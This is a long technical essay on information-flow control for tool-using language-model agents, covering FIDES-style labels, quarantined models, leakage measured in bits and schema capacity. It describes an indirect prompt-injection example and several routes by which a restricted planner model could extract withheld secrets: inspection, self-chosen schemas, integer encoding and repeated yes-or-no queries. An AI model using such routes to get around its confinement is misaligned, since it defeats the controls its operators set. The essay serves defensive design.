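# Leakage channels through information-flow controls on language-model tool outputs

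## How information-flow control keeps tool outputs from a language model

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it. An ordinary access check determines whether a program may open a file, while information-flow control tracks the file's contents through every copy and summary, up to the point where any of them would reach a reader not allowed to see them. Since about 2024, researchers have applied it to language models that use tools, mostly to stop attackers from misusing the models. The same techniques can also withhold part of a tool's output from the model, so that it gets the answer it needs for its task without the record behind the answer.

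### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To give it tools, an application lists functions and their parameters in the prompt, such as a function that searches a mailbox or one that sends a message. The model replies either in prose or with a structured request to call one of these functions. If it requests a call, the application runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then requests another call or writes its final reply. This cycle is called the agent loop. The model that decides which tools to call, and in what order, is the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses "planner" for the program around the model, but here it refers to the model itself, which is simpler when discussing what the model can read.

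On each pass through the loop, the application flattens the conversation into one string and feeds it to the model. Once the application appends a tool result to the conversation, every later input includes it. In the plain loop, the model cannot use a result without reading it.

Suppose a research institute uses a language model to plan experiments on new materials. For each supply order, the model is allowed to learn whether the order is feasible and when it would arrive. Both facts come from a purchasing system, and the tool that looks up an order receives the full record.

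| Field in the purchasing record | Possible values | Size | May the model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | yes or no | 1 bit | yes |
| Arrival | a date | depends on the range of dates | yes |
| Supplier | one of 1,024 firms | 10 bits | no |
| The institute's approval limit | whole dollars, 0 to 65,535 | 16 bits | no |
| Note on how to obtain approvals | free text | no fixed size | no |

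A field with 1,024 possible values holds 10 bits, because each bit halves the remaining possibilities and ten halvings reduce 1,024 to one. The approval limit has 65,536 possible values, so it holds 16 bits. The institute's policy keeps the supplier, the limit and the note from the model, which makes these three fields the excluded information and the model a restricted model. In the plain agent loop, the model would receive all five fields at the first lookup.

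### Labels, joins and the check before a call

Information-flow control starts by labeling data. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records how trustworthy it is. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. A more detailed confidentiality label lists the permitted readers.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If the labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an email example. Priya sends Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, so her email carries the label {Alex, Priya}. Marco, who has no right to the figures yet, also writes to Alex, and his email carries {Alex, Marco}. An agent reads both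 emails and drafts a reply to Marco. The draft takes the label {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the draft's label would include him and the agent could send the reply. For integrity labels that list the people who may have written the data, the join is the union, because anyone who could alter either source could affect the result.

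This rule applies whether or not the draft mentions sales, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input shaped its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem, and for now the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything in the input. Costa and colleagues mention earlier work that finds the messages behind an answer and regenerates the answer from only those messages, with a looser label, but they keep to the strict rule. In practice the whole conversation has a single label, the context label, which can only get stricter as the agent reads more.

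The application compares the labels with the tool's policy before every tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if the request and its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Some policies drop this second requirement in a trusted context, an exception known as robust declassification.

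Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates the check with an agent that handles bug reports for a software project. A stranger files a report whose last lines, disguised as a system message, tell the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. Instructions planted in data to steer the model are called an indirect prompt injection. If the model follows these instructions and reads the file, the context becomes private because the file's contents are labelled private. The posting tool accepts only public data, so the application blocks the call that would post the comment, without having to recognise the attack.

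### How FIDES hides a result

If the context label can only get stricter, an agent that reads one email from a stranger can't use any consequential tool for the rest of the session. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping the data that would tighten the label out of the conversation. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the work between two language models, one that holds the tools and one that reads the untrusted material.

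Suppose the institute runs its lookup through FIDES, has labelled the excluded fields secret, and starts the planner with a public context. The tool returns the record with a label on each field, and the application compares each label with the context's. Feasibility and arrival date are public, so they stay as they are. The labels on the supplier, approval limit and note exceed the context's, so the application stores each of these values in a variable, together with its label, and writes the variable's name into the conversation instead. The planner receives a record with two readable fields and three placeholders like `#lookup_order-result-0.supplier#`, and the context label stays public.

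The planner can still use a value it cannot read by passing the value's placeholder as an argument to another tool. The application replaces the placeholder with the stored value, which keeps its label, and checks the call against the policy. The planner could, for example, have the supplier's name sent to the purchasing office without seeing it.

Many tasks can be completed this way. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls solves it whatever the data are. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is an example. Creating a calendar entry only if one of three emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the right sequence of calls depends on what the emails say. The planner therefore has to observe something about their contents.

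For such cases FIDES has a tool named `query_llm`. The planner writes a question, names the variables it concerns and supplies a schema, which specifies the fields and value types allowed in the answer. A quarantined model, a second language model without tools, reads the hidden content and answers. Constrained decoding restricts its output to text that fits the schema. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also hidden from the planner, and its label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. *SPA* (2026), a later design, uses the same labeling rule and explains that without it an attacker could get untrusted text labeled as trusted by passing it through the quarantined model, for example by having it summarize an untrusted email.

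Another tool, `inspect`, replaces a variable's name in the conversation with its content, and the context then takes on the content's label. In one trace from Costa and colleagues, a user wants a room in a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The planner fetches the reviews, which the application hides from it. It then queries the quarantined model to check whether the rating exceeds 4, inspects the reply, which is "true", and books the room. That word is the only text derived from the reviews that enters the planner's context. Costa and colleagues argue that a single true or false is unlikely to carry an attack, so a policy may let the planner act on it. FIDES ranks answer types by how much information they can carry so that policies can make this distinction.

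### When the planner is the reader to keep ignorant

The planner is trusted in these systems. Costa and colleagues assume that the language models, the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that no adversary directly sees the models' inputs or outputs. The adversary they consider can tamper with data that tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes the same assumption and attributes it to earlier agents of this kind. Hiding tool outputs is meant to stop hostile text from steering the planner, while the confidentiality policy keeps secrets from outsiders.

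The tests of FIDES followed this division, using variables only for data less trusted than the context, never for data more confidential. Microsoft's May 2026 release of FIDES, an experimental feature of its Agent Framework for software developers, also automatically hides only untrusted content. In the bug-report example, the file of secrets enters the main model's context in full, and the application intervenes only when the model tries to post it. Microsoft lists hiding confidential results from the planner among its future directions.

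The institute worries instead that a supplier's name has already leaked once it is in the planner's context, whatever happens to later calls. Several designs from 2026 start from a similar concern, often because the planner runs on another company's servers. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, include the model's own conversation among the places classified data must not go. Their agent writes small programs in the language Scala, and the compiler lets these programs process classified data only through functions that have no side effects. *SlotGuard* (2026) replaces local secrets with typed references before the transcript reaches the model's provider. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, treat a cloud planner as honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but infers what it can from all the data it receives. They observe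 that sandboxes and permission systems limit what an agent does but mostly don't limit what data reaches the planner.

In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted gateway returns a reference number for each protected record, plus a short summary to plan with. The paper's example summary for an invoice is "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday." The same summary would reveal the supplier to the institute's planner, because hiding a record protects only the information that its summary leaves out.

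The institute can use part of FIDES unchanged. A list of readers can exclude the planner just as it can exclude Marco. The application builds the planner's input without the values stored in variables, so they stay out even if the model makes mistakes or tries to get them. The rule for the quarantined model's answers also still applies, so a summary of the note on approvals is as secret as the note.

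The policy check, however, comes before outgoing calls, and the institute needs it where results enter the conversation. `inspect` is a problem for the same reason. In FIDES the planner can call it at will, although doing so makes the context label stricter and leaves fewer calls permitted afterwards. A planner that must not see the supplier's identity could therefore get it by inspecting the variable. Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Framework lists the equivalent tool, `inspect_variable`, among those that may run even in an untrusted context. The institute would have to treat every inspection as a declassification and allow or refuse it on that basis. A declassification is a deliberate release of labelled data, or of something computed from it, to a reader whom the label excludes.

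To keep secrets from the planner itself, the hiding test must also compare every result with a fixed clearance. FIDES compares each new result with the current context label. Once the planner has inspected one secret value, the context counts as secret, and the basic algorithm, as written, no longer hides later secret results. This does little harm when the aim is to protect outsiders, because the stricter context label already limits where the planner can send data. But if the planner must not learn the secrets, one permitted release would expose all the later ones.

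Default labels pose a smaller risk. According to Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled tool output defaults to untrusted and public. If someone forgot to label the purchasing record, the application would still hide it because it is untrusted, but no confidentiality rule would prevent it from being revealed.

A single true-or-false output can leak one bit of a secret, and the planner can ask another question to get another bit. The argument that such an output is safe concerns steering, since one Boolean gives an attacker little room to influence the planner.

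### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Information can reach a reader by two routes. In an explicit flow, a program copies the data, or a value computed from it, to the reader. In an implicit flow, the reader learns something from which action the program took. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) has a compact example:

`l = 0; if (h) { l = 1 } else { skip }; sink(l)`

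Here `h` is secret, `skip` does nothing, and `sink` shows `l` to the reader. The program never copies `h` anywhere, but the reader still learns its value, because `l` is 1 if `h` was true and 0 if it was false.

Noninterference guarantees that a reader would observe the same thing whatever the secret was. A program that sets `l` to 0, sets `l` to 1 if the secret `h` is true, and then shows `l` violates it. Explicit secrecy is weaker because it considers only the commands that a run executed and ignores the branching. When `h` is true, the program sets `l` to 0, sets `l` to 1, and shows `l`. Without the branch, those commands would show 1 whatever `h` was, so the run passes. Observable secrecy is stronger than explicit secrecy but weaker than noninterference. It keeps the branch and blanks out the side that the program did not take. It detects the leak when `h` is true but misses it when `h`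 is false, because the program does nothing on that side, even though showing 0 reveals as much about `h` as showing 1.

Costa and colleagues show that their agent loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Take two states of the tools' data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that have the same public data but may have different secrets. Run the agent from *d*₁ and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to agree on everything public. Noninterference requires the same agreement between *g*(*d*₁) and *g*′(*d*₂), where *g*′ is the combined effect of the calls the agent makes when run afresh from *d*₂, which may be different calls. FIDES does not guarantee this. An outsider who watches the agent's calls can therefore infer a little from its decisions. In the calendar task, for example, a new entry reveals that the mailbox held a meeting request. The analysis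 does not cover timing or the length of network packets, and it assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input.

Costa and colleagues deliberately chose explicit secrecy over the stricter noninterference. Under noninterference, they argue, an agent could in effect never call a tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secret data. An agent that had read a private calendar could not post even a fixed greeting in a public channel, because the decision to post might depend on the calendar. They add that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking data on phones, also use explicit secrecy.

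That argument is fair for an agent whose planner reads secrets and whose observers are outside the system, but it fits less well when the planner is the observer. The guarantee covers an observer who sees the public entries in the tools' data. The planner's conversation is not among those entries, so the institute would need a new proof with the planner as observer. Even then, implicit flows to the planner would remain, because other parts of the system, such as the ordering tool or the quarantined model, now make the decisions that depend on secrets, and the planner sees the outcomes. For example, if the tool refuses a $5,000 order because the price exceeds the approval limit, the planner learns that the limit is below $5,000, even though the limit was never copied to it.

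An application could achieve noninterference toward the planner by showing it only variable names and making sure that the names, error messages and delays never vary with the hidden data. The planner could then carry out only tasks that don't depend on that data. But the institute wants the planner to have arrival dates. If one supplier delivers in a week and another in a month, a truthful date varies with the supplier, so strict noninterference would forbid it. Telling the planner whether an order is feasible raises the same problem if an order counts as feasible only when its price is within the approval limit. A channel is anything the restricted model can observe that varies with the excluded information, so in that case both answers that the institute's policy permits are channels.

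## How leakage is measured and what makes a channel bounded

If even the answers that the institute permits are channels, the institute needs to measure leakage to decide how much to accept. The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. The service might do its job and also pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem and pointed out that the customer will usually see no sign of a leak.

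Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data to its owner. It could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or store it until the owner next calls. It could encode the data in its bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine, which another program would notice as changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information to the owner, and the load a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. He put files and other shared storage in a third category.

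In the institute's system, the purchasing tool and the quarantined model correspond to the service, and the planner to the owner. The feasibility answer and the arrival date are legitimate channels, while the time a lookup takes is a covert one. Lampson assumed that the service might leak deliberately. The purchasing tool probably doesn't, but a quarantined model that has read a planted instruction might, so it makes sense to work out the worst case.

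Lampson's complete remedy for both kinds of channel was to let the customer determine everything the service puts into them. For instance, the customer could compute the bill from a published price list. This doesn't work for an answer that is supposed to depend on the secret record. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he proposed the easier alternative of limiting the channel's capacity. He estimated that a suitably restricted bill could still leak "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating the leak would take much more drastic measures.

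### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain a secret is before any answer arrives. If a secret *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

If all 1,024 suppliers are equally likely, the supplier's entropy is 10 bits. If one supplier gets half the orders and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy is about 6 bits.

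Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer *Y* reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average entropy left once the planner has seen the answer. Take the approval limit, with all 65,536 values equally likely, and suppose an order is feasible exactly when its price is within the limit. The planner asks about a $5,000 order. A "no" leaves 5,000 possible limits and a "yes" leaves 60,536. The planner will hear "no" about 7.6% of the time, and on average the answer gives it 0.39 bits. An order for $32,768 splits the range in half, so the answer gives a full bit.

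These figures depend on how likely each limit was to begin with, which the institute may not know. Capacity avoids this by taking the largest mutual information over all possible distributions of the secret. The capacity of the $5,000 question is one bit, because under some distributions the limit is below $5,000 half the time.

Counting the possible values of a deterministic answer gives an upper limit on its leakage. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*). If the same secret always produces the same answer, the second term is zero and the leakage is the entropy of the answer. For an answer with *n* possible values, that entropy is at most log₂(*n*) bits, reached when all *n* are equally likely. This limit holds whatever the secret's distribution. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, and an arrival date within the next 56 days leaks at most about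 5.8 bits. Randomness in the answer doesn't raise the limit, since it only increases the term being subtracted.

The data-processing inequality extends the limit to everything that happens afterwards. If *Z* is computed from *Y* without another look at *X*, then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Suppose the application rounds the arrival date to one of eight weeks before the planner sees it. The week can't reveal more about the supplier than the date did, and because it has only eight possible values, it reveals at most 3 bits. The planner's reasoning can't increase that amount, however capable the model is. If the planner calls the tool again, though, the tool reads the record again, and that counts as a new use of the channel.

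### Why an average can mislead

The 0.39 bits for the $5,000 order are an average over the two possible answers. The planner gains about 0.1 bits from a "yes" and 3.7 from a "no". The one-bit limit on a yes-or-no answer also applies to the average, so an unlikely answer can reveal more than one bit.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, raised a more serious objection. He wanted a leakage figure to provide a guarantee against a specific threat, that someone guesses the secret correctly in one try, and entropy is a poor guide to how likely that is. When one supplier gets half of the orders, the entropy of the supplier's identity is still about 6 bits, but anyone who guesses that supplier will be right half of the time.

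One of Smith's examples, which *Source-level reasoning* (2024) repeats, is a program that outputs the secret if the secret is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. If the institute applied this rule to its approval limit, again with all values equally likely, we could compare it with a rule that always outputs the remainder when the limit is divided by 8.

| | Output the limit if divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | Output the remainder after division by 8 |
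|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of guessing the limit in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

The first rule is safer by mutual information because it leaks less on average than the remainder rule, but one time in eight it reveals all 16 bits of the limit to the planner. Those cases contribute 2 of its 2.17 bits of average leakage. The other 0.17 comes from the remaining cases, where the planner learns only that the limit is not divisible by 8. The remainder rule always leaves 8,192 possible limits.

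Smith instead proposed min-entropy leakage, which compares the planner's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after the answer. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. Here the chance starts at 1 in 65,536, and the first rule raises it about 8,193-fold, so the rule leaks about 13 bits. Smith (2011) surveys the theory built on this measure, which has its own version of capacity and its own results for channels in sequence.

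Counting the possible answers also bounds min-entropy leakage. The probability that a given answer comes back and the planner's best guess is then correct can't exceed the probability of the most likely secret. Summed over *n* answers, this means the chance of a correct guess rises at most *n*-fold, so min-entropy leakage is at most log₂(*n*). Smith's rule has 8,193 possible outputs, and a designer who had counted them would have seen the 13 bits that don't show up in the average. I expect the count to be the safer figure for a designer who doesn't know how the secrets are distributed.

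### Three meanings of "bounded"

A "bounded" channel can be one whose leakage is limited per use, per unit of time, or in total, and these limits give very different protection.

| Kind of bound | Example | Most that the answers can carry in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Per-use bound | yes-or-no answers, any number of questions | no fixed limit |
| Bounded rate | one yes-or-no answer per hour | 720 bits |
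| Lifetime bound | eight yes-or-no answers in total, across all sessions and copies | 8 bits |

Leakage can accumulate each time a channel is used. After *k* uses of a channel with *n* possible answers, the planner has received one of *n*ᵏ possible sequences, which can carry up to *k* × log₂(*n*) bits. For example, sixteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the 16-bit approval limit exactly, although each answer carries at most one bit. A per-use bound therefore gives a lifetime bound only if the number of uses is also limited. The size of the secret also caps the total, but the whole secret has leaked by the time that cap is reached. If the institute sets a new approval limit every quarter, another 16 bits can leak each quarter.

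Limiting the rate of a leak delays the loss of a secret. At one answer an hour, the supplier and the approval limit, 26 bits in all, could leak in a little over a day. That may be acceptable for a secret that expires the same day, but not for one that must be kept for years. Noise mostly just slows the leak further. Lampson observed that a service can send data reliably through its effect on system performance, however small, as long as the effect isn't zero.

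A lifetime bound also has to cover every route by which answers accumulate. Ten copies of the planner that share their notes, each allowed eight one-bit answers, can collect 80 bits. A quarantined model that keeps memory between calls could read one order's record today and release it bit by bit in its answers about other orders, which a limit on questions about the first order would not stop. To prevent this kind of leak, Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next.

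### What a bit count leaves out

Bits measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities, but some possibilities matter far more than others. The last binary digit of the approval limit is nearly worthless, yet it counts as one bit, the same as whether the note on approvals says that one signature is enough for any order, which may be the only part of the note worth hiding. No general formula accounts for this difference, so the institute has to decide which facts to protect before it sets a limit in bits.

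The planner's prior knowledge matters just as much. A planner with no idea who the supplier is needs 10 bits to identify one firm among 1,024. If it knows from its training data that only four of those firms sell the material, it needs only 2. A yes-or-no answer can at most double its chance of a correct guess, which matters little when that chance is 1 in 1,024 but can make the guess certain when it is 1 in 2. Public information can also make a seemingly harmless answer revealing. An arrival date may reveal little by itself, but combined with a list of every supplier's delivery times, it might identify a single firm. The log₂(*n*) limit still holds for what the date adds, but the planner may already have had most of the information it needed to identify the supplier.

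The change in uncertainty can also mislead, even in its direction, when the planner's prior beliefs are wrong. Suppose the planner is 98% sure that firm A is the supplier and gives firms B and C 1% each, but the supplier is C. It asks whether the supplier is A and is told "no". It now gives B and C 50% each, so the entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.16 bits to 1. Measured by the drop in entropy, it has lost information, yet it now gives the true supplier 50 times the probability it did before. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, use a password checker to show why the quantity of flow is harder to define than it seems. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone later combined beliefs with min-entropy in one measure for observers whose side information may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated.

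The institute can't list the information about its suppliers that a language model already contains. It can limit what its own system adds, but it can't guarantee that the planner will have no information about them.

### Measuring flow through a language model

Counting the possible answers usefully bounds leakage when the answers come from a short list. When a quarantined model writes free text about a hidden record, the number of possible texts, *n*, is so large that log₂(*n*) is useless as a limit. Checking the text for the secret isn't enough either. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets from the ordinary replies of models that refused to reveal them when asked directly. Labelling the whole output as secret avoids the problem, but then the planner gets nothing.

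*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much information flows from part of a prompt to the model's next token. A language model converts each piece of its input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The method, Geometric Information Flow, adds small random noise *U* to the embeddings of a chosen stretch of the prompt. The flow is the mutual information *I*(*U*;*Y*), which is how much the next token *Y* reveals about the noise. If the noise barely changes the model's probabilities for the next token, little information is flowing from that stretch.

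Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they replace the model near the given prompt with a simpler channel that multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and adds Gaussian noise of its own. The mutual information of that channel has a closed form:

½ Σ log(1 + *τλ*ᵢ),

where *τ* is the variance of the noise and each *λ*ᵢ measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond in one direction.

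Štorek and colleagues prove that this score is "locally sound", meaning that as *τ* shrinks towards zero, the true flow exceeds the score by at most an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. The proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, assumes that the model responds smoothly near the prompt. It covers only the effect of tiny changes to one part of one fixed prompt on one next token. The institute's question is much broader, because replacing one supplier's name with another is a jump between distant points, and the planner reads a whole answer. A low score therefore doesn't show that the answer would have been the same with a different supplier.

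The size of the score also depends on the chosen *τ*. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction planted in a job applicant's CV scores 82 bits, while the system prompt scores 27. This comparison helps identify what drove the output, but the 82 bits don't measure how much of anyone's secret leaked, so the institute couldn't deduct them from an allowance.

Štorek and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models, using two benchmarks for prompt injection, AgentDojo and MSB, and one for privacy leaks in web tasks, AgentDAM. For each tool call, they ranked the input tokens by score and checked what share of the top 50 belonged to the planted instruction or the private data, as marked by the benchmark. They then measured how well this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The method averaged 0.91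 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on MSB and 0.75 on AgentDAM, where an older method based on the model's attention weights scored 0.57. It was therefore weakest on confidentiality, which is what the institute cares about, but it could still help a reviewer find the passages of a hidden record that most influenced an answer.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, bounds leakage by restricting what can come out of the model, without measuring the model itself. The agent loads skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, each with a declared list of capabilities such as reading files or contacting a network. A fixed function maps every tool call to the name of its capability if that name is on the list, and to "deny" otherwise. With *D* names on the list, there are *D* + 1 possible results, so an observer of the results gets at most log₂(*D* + 1) bits per call. This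 bound holds whatever the model read and whoever is steering it, by the data-processing inequality.

But Metere's limit of log₂(*D* + 1) bits applies only to an observer who sees nothing except the capability names. A permitted network call also carries an address and other arguments, which can hold far more than a few bits, and checking the call's name does not restrict them. The guarantee also excludes the model's plain messages to the user, which Metere leaves to a separate scanner.

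The institute could apply the idea more strictly by discarding the quarantined model's text and passing the planner only the number of a message from a fixed list. With 11 messages, each answer would carry at most 3.46 bits, even if an attacker controlled the quarantined model completely, as long as the delay before the answer revealed nothing. Metere's example of 10 capabilities and 8 calls has 11⁸ possible sequences, about 214 million. A message to the planner chosen from that many sequences could carry 27.7 bits, more than the supplier and the approval limit combined.

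## Structured return values

The simplest structured answer is a message picked from a fixed list, but most systems use a schema with several typed fields. The planner reads something like `{"feasible": true, "delay": 12, "category": "B"}`, and the quarantined model has nowhere to write a sentence about the supplier. The types in the schema determine how much information it can still pass on.

### How a schema limits an answer

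A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder picks only from tokens that could still lead to an answer that fits the schema. After `"feasible":` it can pick only `true` or `false`. An instruction planted in the record can change which of the two it picks, but can't make it output any other value for that field.

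A system can also let the model write freely and reject any finished answer that doesn't fit the schema. This gives nearly the same limit, but a rejection the planner can see counts as one more possible answer. With either method, an answer that fits the schema can still be false. The schema also has to be settled before the quarantined model reads the record, because a model that could choose the fields could pass information through its choice.

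Suppose the institute's schema has a Boolean for feasibility, a delay from 0 to 63 days and one of four categories. This allows 2 × 64 × 4 = 512 possible answers, so one call carries at most 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 suppliers takes 10 bits, so a quarantined model under an attacker's control could use a single answer to narrow the suppliers down to two.

The institute can lower this figure by ruling out combinations it doesn't need. If the application always sets the delay to 0 when an order is infeasible, only 260 answers remain, or about 8 bits.

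### Capacity by type

| Type | Example | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | feasible or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| Enumeration | one of 4 categories | 4 | 2 bits |
| Bounded integer | delay of 0 to 63 days | 64 | 6 bits |
| Optional field | the same delay, or no value | 65 | 6.02 bits |
| Bounded list | up to 3 entries, each one of 4 categories | 85 | 6.4 bits |
| Fixed-precision decimal | price from $0.00 to $9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
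| Free text | up to 200 printable characters | about 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |
| Unbounded integer | any whole number | no limit | no limit |

An enumeration always limits how much information a return value can carry, but the limit can be too high to prevent a leak. For example, if the enumeration has a value for each of the 1,024 firms, a single return value is enough to identify the supplier.

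Omitting an optional field also conveys information, so a field with *n* values has *n* + 1 possible outcomes. If the planner can distinguish a missing field from an empty one, there are *n* + 2.

A list carries information in its entries, their sequence and its length. Suppose the planner sends ten orders to the purchasing tool and gets the same ten back in a different sequence. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so the sequence alone can carry 21.8 bits. Sorting the list by order number removes this channel without dropping any entries, but sorting it by a hidden price would reveal which order costs most. A list with no maximum length can carry an unlimited amount of information, even if every entry is the same, because its length can be any whole number.

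An integer without bounds can hold any text, since computers already store text as numbers. In ASCII, the four letters of "Acme" are the number 1,097,035,109. In practice, the cap on the model's output limits the integer's length, but the limit is high, and a number with 1,000 digits carries about 3,322 bits, enough for about 400 letters. The same is true of a decimal with no fixed precision.

The model can also leak a smaller amount of information through how it formats the answer. In JSON, a common text format for tool results, the same number can be written as 12 or 12.0, and three fields can appear in six different orders, which can carry another 2.6 bits. The application can close this leak by parsing the values and rewriting them in one standard form before passing them to the planner.

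### Types that cannot hold a command

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) chose types for a different purpose, which was to let a planner act on untrusted material, such as bug reports and product reviews, without following instructions contained in it. Their quarantined agent may return integers and decimals of any size, Booleans, and values from a list that the application's designer has vetted. They reason that a command needs free text, so a number can't contain one.

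Individual fields in their designs do have ranges. For example, their shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for the review's relevance. Together, the two scores carry at most 6.9 bits. The agent uses the median of each score across all reviews.

Their bug-fixing agent shows how quickly small fields add up. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty levels and a list of code regions. Each region has a file number, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles. In a repository of 1,024 files with up to 1,024 lines each, a region can carry 33 bits. Ten regions, together with the category and difficulty, can carry about 337 bits, enough to encode about 50 characters, even though none of the fields is text.

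Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. They don't spell out the attack, but a list of numbers can encode a sentence, and so can one long integer. A planner that receives an unexpected 300-digit number probably won't decode it and follow the encoded instruction, so their argument about commands seems sound to that extent.

That argument is irrelevant to the institute, because its planner may try to obtain the hidden information, and in a system like FIDES the planner writes the question. It could prompt the quarantined model to return the supplier's name as a number, with 01 for A and 02 for B. No attacker is involved, and a quarantined model that works correctly will comply. An unrestricted integer may thus be safe against injected commands and still carry any amount of information.

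### Types that limit how much passes

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues rank types by capacity, from Boolean to enumeration to string, and attach the type to the security label. A Boolean that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted, public email gets the label "untrusted, public, Boolean", so a policy can accept it where it would refuse a string from the same email. A policy could also release confidential Booleans while withholding confidential strings.

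However, the ranking does not track the total number of bits that multiple values can carry. The join of two Booleans is still a Boolean, although together they can carry two bits, so the total must be tracked separately.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, are stricter about the types. In their system, an agent that needs to read risky data starts a child branch, which is a copy of its conversation that it will later throw away. The child reads the data and returns an answer through a checker called `attest-schema`. This checker accepts Booleans, bounded integers, decimals of fixed precision, closed enumerations and formats, and lists and objects of bounded size. It rejects free text, numbers without bounds and open-ended collections. Every answer it accepts therefore has a capacity that a designer can work out in advance. (Their own walkthrough of a support agent includes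 a ticket number typed simply as an integer. The checker as described would reject that, so presumably they left the bounds out for brevity.)

They also separate checking an answer's format from granting permission to read it. In their words, validation "declassifies nothing". A bounded integer computed from a secret record is still secret after the checker accepts it, and only a rule the deployment declared beforehand can give it a looser label. This is the right default for the institute. The nine-bit answer stays hidden from the planner until someone responsible decides that revealing nine bits about a purchase is acceptable, and that person can see from the schema what they are agreeing to.

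Child branches fit the institute's problem less well than the checker does, because the child is another run of the agent and reads the full record. If the institute is worried that the company hosting the model will see the institute's suppliers, a child branch on the same servers exposes them just as the plain agent loop would. The institute would need to run the child on a different model.

### When the planner writes the schema

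In FIDES the planner supplies the schema, and in APPA the parent agent sets the schema when it creates the child. This makes sense when the danger is hostile text, because the planner is protecting itself and has good reason to ask for a narrow answer. But when the planner is the one that must not learn something, this lets it choose how much information it can receive.

If the institute's policy lets the planner read enumerations, the planner can list 1,024 firms as the permitted values and ask which one is the supplier. The answer fits the schema and the type is bounded, yet a single call reveals the whole 10-bit secret. The planner could get the approval limit the same way by asking for an integer from 0 to 65,535. It needn't be malicious to do this, since it might well request the supplier's name to help explain a late delivery.

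Before each query, the application could count the possible answers and refuse any schema that allows more than, say, 512. This limits each answer to nine bits, but the planner can still choose what to ask, and it may ask about the supplier's identity instead of feasibility. To prevent that as well, the institute's designers would have to write the question themselves and let the planner supply only an order number.

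Jacob and colleagues leave the schema to the application's designer. They report that settling the design of their bug-fixing agent took considerable testing on 52 bug reports set aside for development. The designer also can't anticipate every task, so a planner with fixed questions will sometimes fail where one that can choose its own questions would have succeeded.

### What the tests measured

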